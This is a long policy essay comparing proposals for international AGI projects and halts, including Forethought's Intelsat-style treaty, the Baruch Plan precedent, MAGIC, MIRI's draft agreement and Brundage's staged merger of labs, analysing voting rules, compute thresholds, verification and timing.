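The Intelsat agreement named COMSAT as manager, so members never voted on the choice. Forethought's draft treats the choice of contractor as a major decision, requiring two-thirds of the votes. Votes would be allocated by equity, of which the United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, countries in good standing 10%, and later buyers the remaining 23%. A country is in good standing if it has neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked members. Companies could buy equity but would get no votes.

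The United States could always block a choice, because everyone else together has only 48%. Whether it could also choose alone depends on how the organisation counts. The draft does not make clear whether non-members in good standing would vote or only collect profits. It is also silent on shares that companies hold or that nobody has bought yet. If such shares drop out of the total, the arithmetic looks like this:

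| Shares that carry votes | Total | Two-thirds of the total | Votes the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, with countries buying the whole 23% | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| The same, but countries in good standing do not vote | 90 | 60 | 8 |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 51.3 | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 44.7 | None |

No later member would have bought shares when the project picked its first contractor, so one of the last two rows would apply. The United States could therefore make the most important early choice by itself, despite the two-thirds rule. It would keep this power permanently if companies bought all the later shares. It would lose the power once other countries had bought more than 1% of the equity if countries in good standing could vote, or more than 11% if they could not.

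If unsold shares and company shares stay in the total, however, a choice would need 66.7 of the 100 votes from the start, and the nine founders together have 67. Any founder with more than a third of one percent of the votes could block the choice, unless countries in good standing also had votes and used them to make up the difference.

In the proposal's summary, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The treaty text omits the second condition. Under the summary's rule, the United States would have to win over at least five allies, however the organisation counted shares. But the summary does not list the choice of contractor among its examples of major decisions. If that choice counted as an ordinary decision, it would need only a simple majority, which the US would have alone.

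Forethought's central idea is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States make the rest. The choice of contractor should be one of those few, so the founders would need to agree on the voting rule for it before signing. They could borrow Intelsat's formula, which required a fixed number of votes on top of the largest member's. The United States therefore could not have made a major decision alone, however many shares it bought.

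### Labs that do not get the contract

The summary and the treaty text also differ on how they treat other AI companies. In the summary, members agree to ban all frontier training runs outside the project. The treaty text is closer to a licence than a ban, since it only requires approval for training runs above 10^27 FLOP and oversight, which would verify that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. MAGIC, a plan for a single global laboratory, also uses a compute threshold, but to enforce a moratorium.

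Few training runs in 2026 would exceed the threshold. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December. A company that lost the contract could use ten times that much compute to train a model without permission. Other developers may have larger runs, so the rule might apply to a few of them, but it would not stop companies outside the project from building frontier models.

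The threshold might not guarantee the project a larger model than its rivals have. If a leading company would otherwise use 10^26 FLOP, a project that trained at ten times that scale would use 10^27, the most its rivals could use without permission. Oversight of research ability also begins only above the threshold, so a smaller model that could automate AI research would escape it, although this is the ability that Forethought most wants to keep inside the project.

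The organisation could lower the threshold, which, according to the draft, will probably change as training methods improve. The threshold would have to fall at least tenfold to cover most of the Claude models. The draft does not specify whether lowering it would require two-thirds of the votes or a simple majority. With a simple majority, the United States could decide alone how strictly to limit the American companies that had lost the contract.

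Enforcement was easier for satellites than it would be for AGI. In 1965 a presidential order prohibited launches of rival communications satellites from the US, and the American government controlled every American rocket. Private companies own almost all advanced AI chips, so each member would have to use its own laws to stop an unapproved training run in a company's data centre.

Companies that lost the contract could still sell smaller models, bid for later work and buy shares in the organisation, much as AT&T held shares in COMSAT. But AT&T lost only a plan and an experimental system. An AI company would have to limit a business that already has customers and data centres, and it might well sue before accepting shares instead.

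### If AGI arrives during the interim period

Forethought proposes an interim treaty because the project might become a world government. *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that AGI might rapidly improve itself into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Nobody knows how to design a good government with that much power, so Forethought wants the first rules to expire, letting people write better ones after more thought and with AI's help.

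The founders may never replace the interim terms. Under the draft, the United States could hold a majority of the votes when AGI arrived and for up to five years afterwards. If AGI made the country much stronger, it would have little reason to give up that majority. In 1973 the Americans accepted a smaller share in Intelsat after their technological lead had begun to shrink. Forethought concedes that the US may be less willing to accept a similar reduction if its dominance grows.

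Intelsat's record also makes the five-year limit look tight. Its definitive terms took four years from the opening of talks to entry into force, so talks of the same length would have to begin within a year of AGI. The draft sets no start date for talks and has no fallback if the deadline passes. Members might also argue about whether AGI had arrived, and so about when the five years began. A fixed date a few years after the founding would be safer for the allies, because they could negotiate while the United States still needed their chips and machinery.

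Forethought's main answer is to give the other founders physical control. Half of the project's compute would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Forethought doubts that the US would accept this. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. Destroying them would hurt a country that seized the project, but that country could still use the chips on its own territory.

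Forethought would also encrypt the model's weights, if this proves technically feasible, and require two-thirds of the founders to unlock them. It suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. To split a key among nine countries so that any six can recover it, a computer hides the key as the starting value of a randomly chosen curve and gives each country one point on that curve. Any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve and the key, but five reveal nothing about the key, because curves through those five can start at any value. This would protect stored copies well, but it is harder to apply to a model in use, because the chips normally have to read the weights in unencrypted form, often in a data centre that the contractor runs.

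### The contractor's power

A contractor could gain power without stealing the model. COMSAT stood between Intelsat's members and the manufacturers. It had its own engineers, compared bids and bought satellites from competing suppliers such as Hughes and TRW. Members could send technicians to help assess designs, and they could use inventions made under new satellite contracts without paying royalties. The AI draft has no equivalent of COMSAT, so one company might design the model, run the training and report on its safety to governments that could not easily check its claims.

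The danger is greatest if the company can influence the AI's goals. Forethought warns that a privately developed AGI would by default follow the company's chief executive or its board, which could give one person or a small group of shareholders enormous power. Its draft therefore has members set limits, by supermajority, on the document that guides the model's behaviour. Those limits should, for example, prevent the AI from being loyal to any one person or country. The members would also decide when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

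These are sensible powers, but using them takes expertise. A government cannot tell from a written specification whether a trained model will follow it. The organisation would need its own technical staff in place before the first large training run, with access to the training code, the data and the finished model. Hiring two contractors would let each check the other, but it would bring back some of the rivalry that the project was meant to end. With only one contractor, the threat to switch would weaken every year as the company built up know-how. These requirements would not make contracting slower than a merger.

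### How far satellites resemble AGI

Forethought accepts that the comparison has limits, since AGI could be worth far more than communications satellites and would matter more to armed forces. It thinks this greater value could make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal. To address AGI's military importance, it suggests giving a small group of founders full access to the technology and a wider group less access. American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems, and advanced AI would probably face stricter rules.

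The balance of power is different too. In the 1960s, the United States needed its allies to agree on radio frequencies and allow ground stations, but it could build a satellite without them. Europe settled quickly because it had no alternative. The US now depends on foreign chipmaking, which Forethought sees as a reason for it to want a deal. Forethought also admits that stronger allies may hold out for better terms, so the talks could take longer than the two years between the 1962 Act and the 1964 agreement.

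Governments also had far more experience with satellites than they have with frontier AI. American agencies had developed much of the early technology, and no company was selling satellite calls when COMSAT ordered Early Bird. AI companies already have what a new project would need. This makes them good contractors, but it also means they have more to lose if one of them gets an exclusive contract. Forethought expects governments to become more involved because of AI's cost, military value and risks, but does not know whether this will happen soon enough.

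Opposition from companies may be the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more corporations. Investors from many countries would own shares in them, and a government would set rules for responsible development. *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique* contains a table, partly based on Bostrom's opinions, that rates incumbents' openness to an Intelsat for AGI as low and their openness to Bostrom's model as medium or medium-high. Under Bostrom's model, the labs could keep training while governments negotiated, without waiting for a new organisation to start up. But governments would have much less direct control over what the labs built, and outside shareholders could not easily stop a training run.

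## When outside programmes must stop: the Baruch Plan, MAGIC and A Narrow Path

Under Bostrom's model, existing labs could keep training throughout. Other plans would forbid frontier development outside the joint project, so they have to specify whether the ban or the laboratory comes first. If the ban comes first, somebody also has to check that frontier work has stopped. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over a similar question about the atomic bomb in 1946.

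### The American plan to hand over the atom

In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. The US government asked five consultants to work out what its delegate should propose. They were Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. The consultants recommended an international Atomic Development Authority in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Most historians call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, because Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that supervised the consultants.

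Besides inspecting, the Authority would control the world's uranium, run the plants that turned it into explosive material and eventually take over research on atomic weapons. Countries and companies could keep less dangerous work, such as small research reactors. Acheson's committee liked this division because it saw little hope for an agency that could only police national programmes restrained by nothing but a promise.

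The handover would begin with raw materials, move on to industrial plants and end with explosives. Barnard and colleagues put raw materials first because all further progress depended on controlling them. The charter could even make the Authority certify that it had done so before it took on certain other tasks. The Americans would release their secrets in step with the handover:

| Point in the process | What the United States would disclose |
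|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations | Enough theory for other governments to judge the plan |
| Creation of the Authority | Most of the remaining science, but no practical know-how |
| Start of industrial production | The know-how for running the plants |
| Start of weapons research | How to build a bomb |

Acheson's committee also estimated that the earliest disclosure might save as much as a year for a country that already had the industry, scientists and uranium to build a bomb within five years. The consultants warned, however, that an Authority given too little information might never start operating.

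The consultants listed what the United States already had: ore supplies, the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the Los Alamos laboratory and stockpiles. Some activities would have to stop, some facilities would pass to the Authority, and others could continue operating while similar ones were built abroad. Governments would negotiate the schedule.

The report gave no date for the end of American bomb-making. Acheson's committee pointed out that the United States could go on making bombs even after the Authority opened, and that only the US government could decide when to stop. The consultants also reassured American readers that, because plants would remain on US soil throughout the transition, the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down halfway.

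### Bombs last or bombs first

Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes him as an elder statesman who had served presidents since the First World War. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and the stages but was blunter about the order. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a control system was working and punishments for violators were in place. It would share further secrets only after governments had ratified the treaty.

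Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. He argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant from the Authority could have one within 12 months. The Authority's plants would therefore shorten other countries' warning, and a long debate in the Security Council could use up what was left.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. In a telegram to Washington, the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, quoted a report that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. Gromyko's draft convention would have given states three months from its entry into force to destroy their atomic weapons, which only the United States had at the time. He left the system of control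 to later talks.

The Americans understandably refused, since they would have given up their whole advantage before anyone could inspect a Soviet mine or laboratory. Baruch told the commission that earlier attempts at "simple renunciation" had failed and that nobody would trust another one.

The Soviet objection was just as reasonable. Under the American sequence, foreign officials would survey Soviet uranium early on and Moscow would have no veto, while the United States would keep its bombs, its plants and the knowledge to build more bombs for as long as it judged the controls inadequate. Soviet officials could also read the consultants' remark about the favourable American position, because Washington had published the report.

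A better schedule might have helped. The consultants allowed the charter to fix dates, so negotiators could have paired the two sides' steps. For example, the Americans could have closed one bomb plant when inspectors finished surveying Soviet ore. But probably neither government wanted an agreement enough. According to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or even desirable. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the Soviet Union was then secretly developing its own bomb with information its spies had taken from Los Alamos.

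The Soviet Union tested that bomb in August 1949, 41 months after the consultants finished their report. They had expected the American lead to change profoundly over the next five to twenty years, and they thought the Authority would take "a period of years" to reach full operation. Even if everyone had signed, the handover might well have been incomplete when the American monopoly ended.

The same fears would arise over AI, because the countries and companies that are ahead would want to give up their lead last and everyone else would want them to give it up first. Disarmament would also be harder to check, because inspectors can watch engineers take a bomb apart but can't be sure that a company has deleted every copy of a model's weights. AI plans therefore concentrate on stopping new training, which is harder to hide because it needs a lot of chips and electricity.

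### MAGIC: one permitted laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) applies much of the 1946 approach to AI. One highly secure facility would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a compute threshold. The paper suggests 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty.

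The ban would take effect immediately. Governments would order the cloud providers that rent computers to most AI companies to block any larger training run. The paper argues that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons. Members would then have to verify one another's enforcement.

This is quick, but it does not reach a company that owns its data centre. In the longer run, Hausenloy and colleagues would have members track the chips in a directory and stop exporting AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out or break the rules.

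The laboratory's research would proceed slowly and in a set order:

1. **Existing models.** MAGIC would experiment with the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. It would try to build systems that were equally capable but provably safe.
2. **Narrow science systems.** It would then build AI for particular scientific tasks, such as finding medical treatments, and share the results with all members.
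3. **General systems.** If its systems were safe enough, it would move on to AI that could do a large share of human work.

If the laboratory could not prove a system safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. Early scientific results were meant to give countries a reason to join, since sharing a discovery with one more member costs almost nothing.

MAGIC would keep its systems off the internet, divide researchers into compartments and monitor how they lived. Staff could go to prison for breaking confidentiality and could not take a similar AI job after leaving. The MAGIC proposal suggests a neutral country such as Singapore as the site. Alternatively, it allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would permit more varied research but be harder to secure.

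The paper does not address whether governments would agree to any of this or what laws they would need. It does sketch a route, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development would first impose national bans. These bans would become the basis for a treaty and then for MAGIC, so they might come years before the laboratory.

The plan says very little about existing companies. It does not explain how labs would close or who would compensate their investors. It expects MAGIC to attract leading researchers through its funding, reputation and exclusive access to large computers. That is plausible, because MAGIC would be the only frontier employer left, but the plan does not settle how whole teams would move or what would happen to the people MAGIC did not hire.

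Finding a model to start from is also a problem for MAGIC. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, at least ten times the proposed limit. MAGIC would therefore need to get the weights of such a model from a company or train its own, and the paper proposes no way to make a company hand them over. A voluntary merger of companies would avoid this problem.

### A Narrow Path: twenty years without superintelligence

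A year later Miotti helped to write a plan that separates the ban from the laboratory more clearly. Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path*, introduces Miotti as executive director of ControlAI, a campaign group, and as lead author of *A Narrow Path*. The plan has three phases, numbered from zero:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately adopt laws and create agencies to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
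- **Phase 1, Stability.** A treaty and international institutions keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states or because of a secret project.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Scientists develop a proper science of measuring intelligence and of building safe AI, so that people can have very powerful AI and keep control of it.

The joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), belongs to Phase 1, so it would open after a ban on rival projects had taken effect. If the ban lasted 20 years, GUARD could take three times as long as CERN did and still stay within the 20 years. It would exceed that time only if it were as slow as ITER.

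Companies could carry on under Phase 0, but they would need licences for models above a certain size and would have to keep their systems predictable and within known limits. They could not use AI to improve other AI, or build AI that could escape its computing environment.

The ban on AI improving AI covers systems that a computer finds through mathematical optimisation, not code that people write. It exempts most ordinary software but includes the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. In 2024 the ban would mainly have prevented a future danger. Leading labs now use AI in their own research, so the ban would force them to reorganise, and they would probably resist it much more than they would resist a licensing requirement.

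Phase 0 could start quickly because each country would use its own laws, without waiting for the others to ratify anything. But national bans bind only the countries that pass them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an American pause would give around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China would give perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. National bans can therefore cover the negotiation of a treaty only if it goes fast, and they can't cover 20 years.

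### A halt with no laboratory

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, expect that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their draft agreement of November 2025 (condensed in MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026) would halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially for decades, and would not create a joint laboratory.

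The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, in which each would have a veto. A technical body would coordinate the tracking of chips, training and research. The draft sets these limits, which can be compared with what someone could train on 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres:

| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
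| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, governments would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s in their territory, put it in a declared facility and hand over a register of the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

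Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, under supervision. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The authors think governments could locate the large sites in days or weeks, but moving chips could take longer because the declared facilities might need more space. They also suggest a staggered version, in which sites with more than 100,000 chips would comply within ten days and sites with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days.

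The draft would let people keep using existing models, including those above the new limit, but it restricts how much anyone can train them further. A ban on using them could not have worked, because by mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above the limit and companies had published the weights of many of them.

That concession looks riskier now than it did in 2025. The paper said it was not obvious that running the AI systems of August 2025 could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. It also warned that if governments waited until AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, they would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. Labs are now much closer to that point. A treaty signed in 2027 on the 2025 terms could leave companies free to run the models that help most with banned research.

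The draft would restrict research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of training outside monitored sites. Work on specialised AI, such as for medicine or self-driving cars, could continue. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, monitor where they worked and place auditors in former AI labs. Governments would also punish violations. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes such supervision feasible, though very intrusive.

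### What a ban does to the deadline

A ban gives the laboratory less reason to hurry. In the invented example from the start, the treaty enters into force in month 24 and the project's computers are ready in month 48. Rival companies would otherwise have those 24 months to build better models, but an effective ban keeps the frontier roughly where it was in month 24. If the computers arrived two years late, people would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits, but no rival would overtake the project.

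But there is still a deadline, because the ban itself now has to take effect in time. For the first 24 months, companies could train whatever they liked, knowing that a ban was coming. Under MIRI's rule for existing models, a company would benefit from finishing its largest run in month 23, because it could keep selling the result. Governments could remove this incentive by setting the cut-off for existing models at signature or earlier. They would need national laws to stop the training itself before the treaty was in force.

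Inspectors would also have to be ready early. The technical body in MIRI's draft is created with the agreement, and 120 days is very little time to recruit people who understand data centres. A treaty to halt AI would need an interim body like the chemical weapons commission to train inspectors in advance, even if nobody planned to build a laboratory.

MIRI's draft reduces this problem by relying on spies and police as well as international staff. The United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to verify compliance. These services can probably find any site with 10,000 or more H100s, but clusters of under 100 could be very hard to find. Security features built into chips might eventually let inspectors check them remotely. Scher and colleagues think these features need another two to five years of development, so inspectors would at first have to work inside the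 data centres.

A limit on compute also weakens over time. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP when the ban began would need about 1.2 × 10^23 four years later, well under the limit. After ten years it would need 1.7 × 10^20, which 16 H100s could do in three hours. The trend may not last that long, but it explains why MIRI would restrict research and why MAGIC expects further cuts to its threshold.

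This part of the ban would leave skilled people idle. Companies could still employ some of them to run existing models or build specialised ones, and others could work on safety. But researchers who had spent their careers making general models more capable would have to stop. Some might move to a country outside the agreement, where their knowledge would be worth a lot of money.

MIRI's draft cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. Cost need not prevent a similar programme for AI researchers. Paying 10,000 of them $500,000 each would cost $5 billion a year, about half of Anthropic's recent quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure. Giving them work they found worthwhile would be harder.

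A joint laboratory could hire many of the people who lost their jobs because of the ban if it opened on the day the ban took effect and did only safety work at first. MAGIC's first task is to make systems at the existing level of ability safe, and researchers could begin that in rented offices with a modest number of chips. The laboratory would still need permission to train above the limit later, but it could ask with a team already in place.

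The 1946 plans contain another argument for opening the laboratory early. Baruch wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge because otherwise it might not recognise misuse. An inspectorate that did no frontier research could similarly miss a new training method in a secret project. MIRI's draft partly deals with this by letting its technical body examine medium-sized training runs and test the resulting models. Inspectors would learn more about what people could do with permitted methods than about what someone might be doing with forbidden ones.

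### Why exempt any laboratory?

MIRI's main objection to a plan like MAGIC is that an international laboratory could lose control of a superintelligence just as a company could. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make advanced AI follow human values. They therefore see a halt as the only acceptable course until researchers have solved that problem.

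Brundage argues that a joint project with a clear lead can slow down, and the same argument supports the exemption. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk from August 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI said that racing ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. MAGIC could take years over each step and would be required to wait whenever it could not prove a system safe. It would also study models in isolation, whereas companies often discover what a model can do after releasing it to millions of people.

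This deals well with the danger from racing but less well with the danger from ignorance. No one has yet proved a large general model safe. If MAGIC followed its rule strictly, it might never get past its first stage, and its members would be funding a laboratory while development stayed halted. If it relaxed the rule, it would be relying on the judgement of its scientists and the patience of governments that had waited years for results.

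Even careful safety research could increase the danger. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller model, which would make AI easier to understand. Anyone who stole the method could use it to make a large model far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have research vetted before it is shared, even with scientists from member countries. The country hosting a laboratory could also seize its models and its large stock of chips. Baruch's warning about captured plants applies here. A halt with no laboratory would not create this new target for seizure, although the existing data centres would remain.

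Some plans would use both a joint laboratory and a halt, for different levels of risk. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, suggests that countries could allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory. They would ban AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity for everyone, including the laboratory, until sufficient safety measures existed. Somebody would have to judge how risky a planned model was, but the MIRI authors argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

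MIRI leaves open the possibility of a joint laboratory later. Its draft lists several possible conditions for ending the halt, including years of success in solving safety problems and the creation of a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. MIRI and MAGIC therefore disagree mostly about when to build. MAGIC would let its laboratory learn to make AI safe by working on it, while MIRI wants much of that knowledge to exist before anyone trains a larger model.

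If governments chose MIRI's order, they could still use the halt to select a site, settle the voting rules and recruit a team. They would also need to agree in advance on what evidence would be enough to begin. Under the current draft, the United States and China could each veto lifting the restrictions, so either could keep the laboratory from opening. The other could then accept the delay or leave the agreement with 12 months' notice.

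## Merging existing AI companies in steps

Brundage would gradually bring the labs that already know how to build frontier models into the joint project, rather than close them as a ban would. The labs would carry on with their own business in the meantime. The partners would first share buildings and guards, and only later the methods that make one company's models better than another's.

### Security first, models third

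Brundage's "CERN for AI" would be a civilian project, possibly with several sites. A few companies and countries would start it, and others would join over time. The partners would work together first on security, then on safety, then on AI well beyond human ability, and finally share the results with the rest of the world.

When Brundage set out the plan in late 2024, the only secure AI data centres were small. Some chips had a protected area that made a model harder to steal, but it was too small for a frontier model. Many AI companies wanted better protection, but none could put much pressure on Nvidia while demand for chips was so high, so governments would probably have to do it. The partners would also develop chips that report their location and resist tampering. The US National Security Agency might regularly try to break into the finished data centres. Companies could share a site's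 power supply and guards while each kept its own chips there.

In the second step, each company's experts would attack the other companies' models to find flaws. Outside scientists could study how the best models work internally without receiving copies of them. The companies would also combine their safety policies into one, and governments and the public would discuss how much risk to accept. One possible limit is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for each new level of capability.

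In the third step, the companies merge their frontier work. Brundage expects progress to speed up then, because no single company has close to a majority of the world's AI compute. Companies also often surprise each other with their results, which suggests that each knows things the others don't.

| Step | What the partners share | What each company still has to itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure chips and data centres** | Designs, sites, power and guards | Its chips, models, training methods, staff and customers |
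| **Safety research** | Safety methods, and access to each other's models for testing | Its training methods, products and most of its compute |
| **Scaling up** | Compute, engineers and training methods, for one or a few models | Work below the frontier, and whatever it has not yet pooled |
| **Distribution** | The finished models, or weaker versions of them | Undecided, since the plan leaves open who may sell what |

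Brundage puts security first because a model built with everyone's best methods would probably be stolen, perhaps by someone reckless. Safety comes next because capabilities could rise very quickly once the partners combined their efforts. The order also suits the companies, which give up little in the first two steps.

Neither of the first two steps would stop the race, and Brundage expects companies to keep training better models. If these steps took three years, companies might build the dangerous systems separately before merging anything important. The steps can overlap, and Brundage would negotiate some of the third step's legal and commercial terms early. But the first joint training run has to wait for secure data centres, which the partners would still have to design.

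### Why companies might agree

Brundage's ratchet, in which partners take turns to raise the share of compute they contribute, would begin cheaply. One percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 would have been almost $100 million. If every partner began at 1% and tripled its share every six months, the shares would rise to 3%, 9%, 27% and then 81% after two years. Brundage hopes that no single round would expose anyone to a major commercial or military risk, but the jump from 27% to 81% would. Smaller increases would be safer but take longer.

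Promises that bind only if others join would help companies merge in steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will accept evaluators inside its offices but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that improves AI. A company that believes this will not hand over a quarter of its compute while its rivals keep all of theirs.

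Brundage lists several other reasons why companies and governments might join. Companies might fear that governments would otherwise nationalise them or regulate them out of existence. Chipmakers, energy firms and builders could earn money from the project, and AI companies could gain prestige. Some people in the industry might think joining was right. Governments could spend less on competing with each other's military AI, and poorer countries could get access to technology they would otherwise miss. These reasons are weakest for the leading company, because it would contribute more know-how than it received. It would probably join only under a credible threat of regulation.

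Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Brundage, who is not a lawyer, suspects that companies would need special permission to cooperate, since antitrust law has no exception for safety. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 may already offer a way to grant that permission. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and it gives the participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used this provision in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It might fairly easily cover secure data centres and safety testing, but a permanent merger of the industry's best products would be much harder to justify under it.

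### Rivals outside the project

Smaller AI projects could carry on as before, because the plan covers only the most capable systems. If a country built a frontier model outside the project, members would watch it with their intelligence services, much as they do now. Brundage thinks the project would stay ahead, because it would take in ideas from everywhere and share only some of them. It could also use its own AI to look for signs of a secret programme, such as a group of scientists who suddenly stop publishing.

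The project would divide its technical secrets among different groups of staff so that no single leaker could reveal them all. Brundage admits that this could make it harder for outsiders to trust the project, and that the partners might have to rely on their larger supply of chips instead. That advantage may not last either, because China is building its own chip industry. A lead also does not protect against abilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands, such as designing biological weapons.

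A member could also run a secret project and use its vote to slow the joint one down. Brundage suggests giving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no company or country to favour. But such a panel would need a lot of help to judge whether a training run was safe.

### One lab from each superpower

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would start with the merger. A leading American lab and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would combine their talent, knowledge and intellectual property in a new organisation, which Goldstein and Salib playfully call OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into this organisation rather than into an existing lab. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country.

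The argument begins with the danger of a race. If one superpower seems about to gain a decisive military advantage, the other may attack while it still can. Nuclear disarmament worked partly because it freed money for other things, whereas giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up its medical and economic benefits. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader could instead let its rival catch up immediately. Neither country could trust a bare promise to share, because the other could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. If they jointly owned the world's best lab, each would know it had the best model.

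This works only while the joint lab is the best. Goldstein and Salib rely on high pay, excellent colleagues and the world's largest stock of compute to keep it that way. A government could still run a secret lab, and its staff at the joint one could bring ideas home. Goldstein and Salib see such leaks as an advantage because they help both countries progress together, while Brundage would divide up secrets to prevent them. Both views make sense for their own plans. Leaks to the other superpower do little harm if it is already a member, but leaks to anyone else are still harmful.

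The two countries would also each get roughly half of the compute used to run models. This would be harder to carry out than sharing weights, because chips cannot be copied and each government would need to know how many the other had. Only two governments would have to agree to the plan, which might shorten the talks. But they are the two with the least reason to trust each other, and their export controls, security reviews and courts would affect the merger.

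### A laboratory for the most dangerous models

The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would leave companies intact, because it reserves only very high-risk AI for a joint lab. Other higher-risk AI would need a licence, and low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated rules. Besides the lab, the convention would also create a political council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and a way of settling disputes. A core group of countries could adopt the rules first.

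A company could therefore keep all its existing products and lose only the right to build its most dangerous next model on its own. This would make compensation much cheaper than in a full merger. However, the lab would have to be open before any company reached the limit. Otherwise, the rule would act as a ban until the lab opened.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) compares such a lab with a national "AGI Manhattan Project" and examines how it should protect sensitive information and respond if its work revealed a threat to global security. The paper draws on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle pathogens such as Ebola, for ideas about how to run the lab. Scientists can bring a dangerous experiment to one of these laboratories and then return to their own institution. An AI company might likewise bring a small study of a model's behaviour to the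 joint lab. A frontier training run is harder to move because it needs the company's code, data and engineers for months.

### Paying labs to take part

Rufo Guerreschi's plan depends on making participation profitable for AI companies. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* describes a consortium that governments would control and AI companies would join as partners. The companies would contribute expertise, staff and part of their intellectual property in return for a share of the consortium's revenue and permanent access to its technology. They could keep developing and selling their own models within agreed safety limits.

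Governments and firms would guarantee some of that revenue by signing contracts for the lab's services before they existed. The designers want the terms to raise each company's stock market value, since executives answer to shareholders. The first seven labs and states to join would also get temporary financial and decision-making advantages.

The initial investment would be at least $15 billion, mostly from investors whom the project would repay from its earnings. Private investors could hold non-voting shares. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative wrote in 2024 that this sum might have to grow fivefold to tenfold each year, reaching between $375 billion and $1.5 trillion after two years. Anthropic's compute spending has grown more slowly, but at the rate it was spending in the third quarter of 2026, $15 billion would last about four and a half months.

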